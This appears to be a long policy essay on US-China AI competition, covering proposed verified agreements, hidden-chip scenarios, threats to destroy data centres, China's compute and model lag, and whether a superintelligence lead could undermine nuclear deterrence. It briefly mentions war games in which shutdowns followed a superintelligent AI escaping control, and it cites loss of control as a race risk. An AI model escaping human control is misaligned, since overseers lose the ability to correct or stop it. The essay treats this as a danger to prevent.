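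A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement describes how Plan A's approach might fail. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model smarter. American regulators are busy with dozens of other complaints, and by the time they act, several companies have copied the technique. The reader doubts that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and is more confident that governments could control chips and factories.

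Even a successful agreement would not cover all military AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors might be able to check a training cluster but not be allowed to examine the software in a drone.

### If 5% of the chips stay hidden

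Kokotajlo's team imagined China cheating with a project beneath a hydroelectric power station, and estimated how much power and how many smuggled chips the project could get. They concluded that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This conclusion assumes that progress depends heavily on compute and that few of the open projects' new algorithms leak. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions.

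The AI Futures Project also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the same relationship held for covert projects, a project with 5% of the chips would have 3.3 times as much compute as a project with 1.5% and would progress about 2.3 times as fast.

| Share of chips hidden | Time needed, if 1.5% takes 10 years | Time needed, if 1.5% takes 15 years |
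|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 5% | 4.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 10% | 2.7 years | 4 years |

With 5% of the chips, a secret project that started in 2030 could succeed in 2034, about when Plan A's open projects would pause. The open projects would have 19 times as many chips. By the same calculation, they could work about eight times as fast and reach the same point in around seven months if governments lifted the limits. They would probably win a race that they knew about, but the agreement is meant to prevent such a race.

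Hiding 5% of chips would be more dangerous under MIRI's halt than under Plan A. Plan A keeps adding monitored chips, so the hidden ones become a smaller fraction of the total each year, while under a halt the monitored projects stop advancing. Scher and colleagues therefore stress the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share.

With ten times as much compute as China, the United States could hide ten times as much if both countries concealed 5% of their own. Beijing would therefore need a more accurate inventory of American chips than Washington would need of Chinese ones.

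Kokotajlo argues that people who think a small covert project could succeed quickly should be even more worried about having no agreement, because if such a project could build superintelligence in two years, today's much larger projects could do it in months. This is a good argument for trying to slow the large projects, but it does not make a covert one easier to find.

Better algorithms would shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after 13 months, 1.5% of the chips could do what 5% could do at the start. After five years, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could do the work of about 3,900. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

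MIRI would ban the research. Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement would also stop researchers from sharing their discoveries. The project replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another reader pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both learned of an extremely efficient method, each government could run it in secret.

These measures only delay the problem. Alexander concedes that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, countries that do not trust each other cannot make an agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few such computers.

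### Mutually assured compute destruction

One risk of Plan A is that companies would keep building data centres during the deal, which would make an intelligence explosion faster if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. As a result, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

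The AI Futures Project's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo would use two methods together. New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build in one such as Canada, so that either could seize or destroy the other's without bombing its homeland. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect states to threaten sabotage under MAIM with or without a deal.

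Forethought doubts that threatening to destroy a violator's data centres would work. A government might have only days to detect a violation and destroy the data centres before the violator finished its model or copied it elsewhere. Fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking, could here keep a government from punishing a violation, since it would lose its own data centres too. And because factories and robots could quickly rebuild data centres, Forethought thinks a government serious about enforcement would have to destroy most of its rival's physical economy and accept the same in return.

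China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country would keep its pre-deal compute in storage, safe from destruction. In 2040 China would have a bit more than half as much compute as the United States, but after mutual destruction it would have a tenth as much. That would restore the American advantage, so a US president who regretted the deal might see some benefit in ending it this way.

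Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be high, because otherwise governments would threaten to destroy data centres over tariffs. With a high cost, they would do it only to stop something they feared more than the economic loss. He concedes that other governments might not dare to act if an American company made a fairly convincing case that its superintelligence would be safe. But they would at least have had years to study the evidence, which he considers much better than the present situation.

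Friedman thinks that vulnerable data centres could cause a conflict. Unlike nuclear submarines, they would not survive a surprise attack, so in a crisis each side might seize or destroy the other's first. The shut-off codes are safer in this respect than foreign sites, because a false alarm might interrupt computing for only a few days if chips could restart when the codes resumed. Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with interests of their own. Kokotajlo answers that hosts would gain money and influence, and that China could build elsewhere if Canada refused.

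Forethought would rather avoid the problem by banning new data centres and letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he prefers more chips because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and spare compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Forethought's best argument is that limiting chips first keeps options open, since governments can allow more later but will find it very hard to destroy data centres that the economy already depends on.

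### Giving up the American lead

Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues that these benefits might persuade Beijing to sign but would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Even if both governments fear the same catastrophe, they may find no division of power that satisfies them both. Forethought, which is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, worries that if the deal collapsed without the data centres being destroyed, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed.

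Kokotajlo gives American officials three reasons to accept a verified agreement to slow or halt AI development, and thinks any one of them could be enough. A race could end in loss of control over AI, a world war, or a struggle in which a president or chief executive uses superintelligence to become a dictator. Officials who prefer American to Chinese leadership because the United States is a democracy should care about the risk of dictatorship.

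Friedman's objection is strongest if developers can probably control superintelligence, because an agreement would then certainly reduce American power but might not improve safety. If developers cannot control it, the United States would be giving up an advantage that it could not safely use.

He also thinks Plan A expects too much of both governments. The president cannot easily reorganise private laboratories and data centres without Congress and the courts, and the Chinese Communist Party has little experience of independent audits or of disclosing military work. Friedman reports that its own authors individually put the chance of Plan A happening at 3% to 15%, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted the plan.

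### Counting chips and counting missiles

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole idea in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank. They argue that AI is a general industrial capability, so governments cannot count and cap it as they do missiles. The same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the number of weapons. They also expect China to cheat, because American courts would enforce the rules on American companies while the Communist Party could exempt Chinese ones.

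The objection is strongest against an agreement on how countries use AI. Plan A and MIRI's treaty mainly limit how developers train it, and training at the frontier takes large numbers of chips that inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to deny China chips and the machines that make them, which also requires knowing where these go. The smuggling and cloud rentals they cite as evidence of gaps in the controls happened while Beijing had no reason to stop them. An agreement would give it one, because unexplained chips could end the deal.

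The objection about cheating is harder to answer because violations may be harder to uncover in China. An American company that broke the rules might be sued, or exposed by whistleblowers or a free press, while a Chinese official who reported a secret state project would risk prison. Inspectors would therefore need to rely more on physical evidence in China than in the United States.

Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany violated in the 1920s and 1930s while other governments knew and did little. Those governments lacked the will to respond more than the ability to detect violations, which supports Forethought's doubts about punishment. The Soviet Union did cheat undetected, running a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning them, but that convention had no inspections.

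### New START and the Iran deal

Two recent agreements included inspections, and both ended for political reasons. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

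Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and let inspectors monitor its nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 anyway, a little over two years after the limits took effect, and Iran began to exceed them the next year.

In both cases, inspectors gave each government the information it needed but could not persuade it to stay. This supports Friedman's argument that monitoring can show whether a country is keeping an agreement but gives it no reason to continue. Plan A would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036, and MIRI's halt might have to survive many more. New START was a Senate-approved treaty, whereas the Iran deal was an executive arrangement, and an AI agreement made the same way as the Iran deal would be just as easy to abandon.

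Past arms control agreements achieved more than their endings suggest. The first START treaty, signed in 1991, and New START helped limit the two largest nuclear arsenals for most of three decades. Even the Iran deal gained time, which would also be the purpose of an AI agreement. Alexander concludes that governments should plan to get what they need from a deal within a decade or two.

The collapse of an AI agreement would be more dangerous than the collapse of the Iran nuclear deal. The Iran deal's negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb if it broke the agreement, so that other countries would have time to respond. If Plan A broke down in 2033 and nobody destroyed the new data centres, an intelligence explosion might take two weeks.

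### Preparing before there is a deal

Many supporters and critics of these plans would begin with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues would put transparency and confidence-building before any halt. Friedman favours narrow obligations, inspections of declared civilian data centres and concessions that either side can reverse. IFP wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to lead a consortium with industry to test monitoring devices and build a fully verifiable data centre.

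Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to do the same. For example, the US government could require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which may now take about half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He thinks it would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy so much American work. That reasoning is weaker if, as Graylin argues, most Chinese advances are original.

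His team has run about 100 war games on AI. The American and Chinese players have often agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. Real governments that waited that long would also lack monitoring equipment, unless engineers had started work on it a year or two earlier.

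## Whether China is racing, and how far behind it is

Several of the American options assume that China is trying to build superintelligence. If it isn't, and wouldn't start, the United States loses its main reason to race. There would be no Chinese superintelligence project to stop by attacking China's AI programme or to deter by threatening sabotage. Export controls would still serve the narrower purpose of limiting what AI adds to Chinese military power. The United States could also slow down on its own, so a verified agreement would be less urgent. Talks about accidents and work with allies would be useful either way.

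How far behind China is matters whether or not it is racing. If China is racing but two years behind, American developers have time for safety work. But if it is only two months behind, it could become a serious rival soon after its leaders decided to race, even if they aren't racing now.

### What China seems to want

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want AI to make other industries more productive, much as electricity did. Their main programme is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It promotes AI in factories, hospitals, transport, energy and government, and calls for AI agents and devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027. Goujon and colleagues find that target vague and hard to measure, but it indicates what officials are supposed to work on.

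Chinese leaders' public statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this account. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications. A national safety framework published that September treated loss of human control as a risk to prevent. Beijing also left Washington's term "super intelligence" out of its summary of the September 2026 summit.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of a US-China race to superintelligence is mostly American. He saw little evidence that Beijing was in such a race, but warned that one could start if each government believed the other was racing. The timing gives his argument some support. Aschenbrenner's essays and the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project both appeared in 2024, whereas Graylin says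 that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025. But even if the claim began as American rhetoric, China could have started racing since then.

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning and the final goal was superintelligence. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told employees in July 2026 that the company was still committed to AGI, and DeepSeek has the same aim. The government spends heavily on the technology these companies need. It has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, with robotics as a key target. Chan compares the government's effort to build a domestic chip industry to the Manhattan Project.

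None of this evidence can rule out a secret decision to race. Public plans show where ministries and local governments will direct money, but states don't have to publish their most important projects. The United States hid the Manhattan Project even from most of Congress. Company statements show what founders want, or what they think recruits and investors want to hear. They don't commit the government, and Graylin concedes that Beijing can direct private firms when it thinks vital interests are at stake. Spending is harder to fake, but a new chip factory could make chips for hospitals, the army or a superintelligence project.

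Beijing's limits on imports of H200 chips are more informative, because they leave Chinese developers with less computing power. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within three years would probably take every chip it could get. Beijing has also pushed some leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. This looks like preparation for a contest lasting a decade or more, though it could also be preparation for a later race using chips that Washington cannot cut off.

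Most likely, several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI as fast as their chips allow, and the state supports them but has not made superintelligence its own goal. A covert state programme is possible, but it would need a lot of compute, which outsiders can partly measure.

### Compute and chips

American companies have roughly seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution (*America and China*, Freedom Frequency, November 2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Neither figure is a direct count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

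Single sites are easier to study. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how they made it:

1. They bought satellite images and used the size and number of cooling units to estimate how much computing equipment the buildings could run. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts.
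2. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and blurred colours from moving fans, and judged that three of the four were running.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's past sales to work out which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They converted these into the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

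That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 2 is still growing, and by 27 November Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the site will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

These percentages compare only two sites. At least two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the national gap is smaller than the gap between the largest sites.

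The gap in new chips is larger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises this as about 25 times less compute. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

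China has suppliers other than Huawei, and many of Nvidia's chips go to countries other than the US, so the ratio of US to Chinese supplies of new chips is less than 25 to one. If it is still above seven or nine to one, the national compute gap will grow. Wang thinks the gap is already growing.

### Models

The latest estimates, from November 2026, put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. Wang gives that range, and Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives nine months as the upper end. Earlier in the year, some people thought the gap had nearly closed. After the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)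 put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

More careful measurements found a larger gap. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that developers could not have trained on. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), studied Kimi K3 using Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

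| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
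| scaling01, July 2026 | Time for China to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on Epoch AI's index | About 11 months |
| Wang, November 2026 | American and Chinese developers | 6 to 9 months |

The two indexes give different results for Kimi K3 because they combine scores differently. The testing firm Artificial Analysis chooses how much each benchmark counts, and in July it gave more than half the weight to coding and agent tasks, where Kimi K3 is strong. Epoch AI's index instead estimates how hard each benchmark is. It assumes that a model's expected score is

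P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so a good result on a hard test raises a model's estimated capability more than the same result on an easy one.

Results also vary by subject. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building web pages, but did much worse in a simulated attack on a company's network. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never gained the ability to run any code it chose, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

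The lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The backward lag is the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, and the forward lag is the time China will need to match today's best American model. If American progress has sped up and Chinese progress has not, the forward lag is longer. The forward lag matters more for strategy because it measures how soon China could have the system American leaders are worried about.

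Release dates also distort the figures. A new Chinese model narrows the gap for a few weeks, until an American company releases a stronger one. Tests of public models also understate the American lead, because American companies use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview at least six weeks before its launch.

Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index on 8 December. The best, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. About six of the 14 extra points came in little more than a month, when the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. Not all of the increase reflects slower Chinese progress, because Artificial Analysis also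 changed its index to give more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, which exposed weaknesses that the old index had missed.

The gap in compute is more consistent with the gap in models than it appears. If effective compute doubles every three months, having seven to nine times as much compute corresponds to a lead of about eight to ten months. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which at that rate corresponds to about five and a half months. Most of the measured lags between models are within or close to this range of five and a half to ten months.

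Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over research, and estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage could make an American company's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. He concludes that the United States has room to slow its frontier research for safety, since it could match China's pace with a fraction of its own compute. His conclusion depends on the United States protecting its models and algorithms from theft, and on export controls continuing to work.

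### Talent, electricity and use

Graylin says China trains about half of the world's AI researchers, but many of them work in the United States. Wang says higher pay and access to more compute attract them. The chip gap therefore also contributes to China's loss of talent. China still has more companies than the United States that can produce a strong AI model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier developers and dozens of capable Chinese ones, so the failure or defection of one company would harm China less than the United States.

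China is far ahead in electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, ten times as much as the United States. Much of that is wind and solar, which produce less than their rated capacity, but Chinese AI developers are short of chips rather than power.

Which country leads depends on the kind of use. Developers download Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones. Graylin reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. China also accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. But American companies earn much more from their models than Chinese companies do.

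China's price advantage may also be shrinking. In the spring, Graylin estimated that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. By December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A model with a lower price per word can still cost more per task if it uses many more words.

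### Competing over use

If the contest is mainly about who uses AI best, the United States should judge its policy by what factories, hospitals and armed forces can do with AI, and care less about reaching superintelligence first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for focusing on use in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, which are useful across the whole economy, such as electricity and computers. He argues that countries gain lasting power more by spreading these technologies widely over decades than by inventing them first.

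His main example is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemical research, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought new machine tools and methods into many industries, and it pulled ahead in productivity. A century later, Japan was in a similar position to Germany. It led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

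On this view, the United States should train many more people to apply AI, including at community colleges, and help smaller firms adopt it. It should also compete abroad. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, proposes selling American computing power widely, but not to China. Huawei has left an opening for this by putting off sales of its AI chips abroad, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

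Technical standards are part of the same competition. If countries adopt rules for wireless networks that suit Chinese equipment, Chinese companies can sell robots and sensors there without redesigning them, while competitors have to adapt theirs. According to Goujon and colleagues, Beijing develops a technology at home, shows that it works, and uses that success to win support for its preferred standards. The network rules that Goujon and colleagues want allies to adopt could limit China's foreign sales.

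Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. If so, the United States has the advantage in a contest to spread AI. Goujon and colleagues are more worried, because China makes most of the devices through which AI will enter factories and homes. Both could be right, since American companies could lead in AI for office work and Chinese companies in AI for machines.

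The diffusion argument is weakest if an intelligence explosion is close. Rival countries had decades to adopt electricity, which could not improve itself. AI that does AI research could improve faster than businesses can absorb it, and could also do much of the work of adopting it. Ding's history is a good guide to a slow transition but offers little evidence about a fast one.

### If China changed course

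China might change course. Its companies already have the ambition, and its government can concentrate resources quickly. Sullivan and Feldman warn that an American breakthrough could prompt the change.

Compute would limit how far a sudden change of policy could take China. Epoch AI finds that data centre buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the first structure to full operation, but Beijing could reassign existing chips much sooner. If a leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as the leading Chinese one, merging all Chinese compute would give China more than the American company has, provided the Chinese company holds less than about 29% of its country's total. But the chips differ in type and location, so a merged project could not use all of them for one training run. Merging them would also take computing away from the factories and services that AI Plus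 is meant to help.

Washington would probably see some signs of such a change. Beijing might drop its limits on buying Nvidia chips, merge rival companies, stop publishing research or restrict its scientists' travel. It could hide a small project, but hiding a merger of the country's main developers would be much harder. The United States could therefore compete mainly over the use of AI while watching for these signs and keeping enough of a compute advantage to respond. That would work if a Chinese project needed a year or more to catch up, but it would be much riskier if China could steal a finished American model.

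## Whether being first would bring dominance or war

An American lead of six to nine months could decide the contest or matter very little, depending on whether superintelligence could take away China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. China had about 600 warheads in 2025. As long as some would survive an American attack, the United States cannot safely invade China or force it to give up anything its leaders consider vital.

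James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks this is very unlikely. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads but still cannot safely invade it. Fearon argues that AI, including superintelligence, will not change this.

### What superintelligence would have to do

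An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of China's nuclear forces at almost the same moment. If China had 100 separate targets and an American attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be about 37%. Even at 99.9% for each target, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived.

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a country with much better AI might find them. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and in clear weather laser satellites might find even a stationary one, down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Fearon replies that China could use decoys, and that combining so many uncertain readings may be too hard for any computer. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment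 told 80,000 Hours that a decoy can be as simple as an underwater speaker playing a recording of a submarine. But he said the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits.

China also carries missiles on trucks. AI could search satellite images for them much faster than human analysts, and even a rough location would help an attacker who was willing to bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. But China has cheap countermeasures. It could hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks and drive the real ones faster, none of which requires AI as good as America's.

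An attacker could try to block the order to launch the weapons instead of destroying them. A cyberattack might disable warning systems or delay orders until American missiles arrived. Fearon suggests disconnecting command systems from outside networks and protecting messages with random codes printed on paper. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, so it would not know whether the attack would work. Even cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country.

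Missile defence could stop any weapons that survived, but the defender usually has to spend more than the attacker. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. AI could make interceptors cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s, which would make the two weapons cost the same. An interceptor costing $100,000 would give the defender the advantage, but that would require a hundredfold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and overheads account for 49% to 69% of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs only two- to threefold, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production.

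China could also use AI to make its missiles cheaper, and it could add decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. He adds that even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling a small nuclear bomb into an American city, the way criminals smuggle drugs.

The United States might instead outgrow China economically. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that superintelligence could produce enough growth to transform the distribution of power among countries. But a vastly larger economy has not let the United States overthrow North Korea's government or stop its weapons programme. A richer United States would have more influence over other countries and could buy more satellites and interceptors, but those would still have to work before it could disarm China.

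### How long a lead would last

China needs time to put these countermeasures in place. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States had fully developed long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could build a more secure force. An intelligence explosion might give the United States a similar lead before China's countermeasures are ready.

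The attacker also needs time. Fearon expects long delays between designing a weapon and using it well, because people have to build factories, train units and settle thousands of small decisions. China could see the United States launching the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes, and start to respond before the system was ready.

Fearon's argument is weaker against methods that need little visible construction, such as cyberattacks. He admits he does not know what a country could do if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail the people who run its nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think any particular attack would work.

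Espionage could also shorten a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and that it will struggle to get that far ahead if they can steal its models. They rate the security of AI companies at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means that a company can resist the most capable states. But theft would help China least in an intelligence explosion, when a decisive advantage is most likely, because a stolen model might be badly out of date within a month and China would have much less compute to run it.

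If AI keeps improving at its present pace, a lead of six to nine months probably won't let the United States disarm China. The case for dominance depends on a sudden leap that produces usable weapons before China can adapt.

### The Manhattan Trap

Many supporters of a race expect that leap. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument and tries to show that racing would then defeat its own purpose. Its argument about war goes as follows.

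1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. Governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. China would therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival.
4. It would have to act before the United States finished, because afterwards it could no longer resist.
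5. Chinese leaders might decide that a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than submission.

Supporters of a race already rely on the first two premises, since the United States has much less need to win the race without the first, and China has no clear reason to race without the second. Better security would not solve the problem, because China may keep pace if its spies can steal the research and has more reason to attack if they can't.

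The fifth premise is the most doubtful. An attack on the United States could bring nuclear retaliation, which Chinese leaders would fear as much as American dominance. Katzke and Futerman reply that retaliation would not be certain, because Washington would want to avoid nuclear war too. They cite a war game in which countries that were behind in AI regularly attacked the country that was ahead. The game is weak evidence because its players don't suffer the consequences of starting a war. But real leaders have also taken great risks. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

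### Whether the exceptions hold in 2026

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions, in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war.

China may not fully realise what is at stake in 2026, although CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities. Katzke and Futerman say that if China is unaware, the United States has no reason to race. This is slightly overstated, because American leaders might want to finish before China became aware. But that would require China to remain unaware until the end. President Trump has said publicly that whoever wins AI wins, and an American breakthrough is one of the events most likely to alert China.

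The United States might try to keep its project secret, but it could hide only some of the software, not the data centres. Beijing would then know that the project existed but not how close it was to success. That could be more dangerous than full visibility, because Chinese leaders might attack prematurely for fear of missing their chance to stop it.

China is behind in both models and compute, so it has little reason now to expect to win the race. If the race became close enough for Chinese leaders to be confident of winning, the United States would have almost no lead to use for safety work.

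Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the volume that includes Fearon's, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, China would want American research to continue so that it could steal the results. This fits Beijing's emphasis on using AI across the economy and its willingness to limit imports of American chips.

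China's restraint may therefore depend on its leaders continuing to think they can tolerate coming second. Mueller advises the United States, while it is ahead, not to oversell AGI's military potential. He concedes that the government has less influence over such beliefs than AI companies do, since they attract investment by making bold claims.

### How shifts in power cause war

A country that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now, even if a peaceful settlement would be better for everyone. Suppose the United States and China are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and war would do 15 worth of damage to each side. Fighting would give each an average of 35, so both would do better with an even split, which gives each 50.

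Now suppose superintelligence would raise America's chance of winning to 90%. The United States could then expect 75 from a war, so it would reject any deal that left China more than 25. China would do better to fight now, when it could expect 35. Washington could promise China 40, which both sides would prefer to war today, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it had superintelligence. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

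Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more destructive. If war did 60 in damage to each side, fighting now would leave China with −10, which is worse than giving up the entire prize, so China would wait. But if its leaders thought they could keep a war limited, they would expect less damage, and attacking might again look worthwhile. The possibility of a small, non-nuclear attack is therefore very important to the Manhattan Trap argument.

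Countries also go to war because they disagree about who is stronger. Suppose two countries are disputing something worth 100, each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 15 by fighting. Each then expects to gain 55 from war, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. Rendall and colleagues think AI will encourage such mistakes because AI is hard to count and tests measure it poorly. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already hacked its systems. Fearon sees a benefit in uncertainty about hacking, because commanders who suspect that an enemy has penetrated their networks will be less confident about starting any complicated operation.

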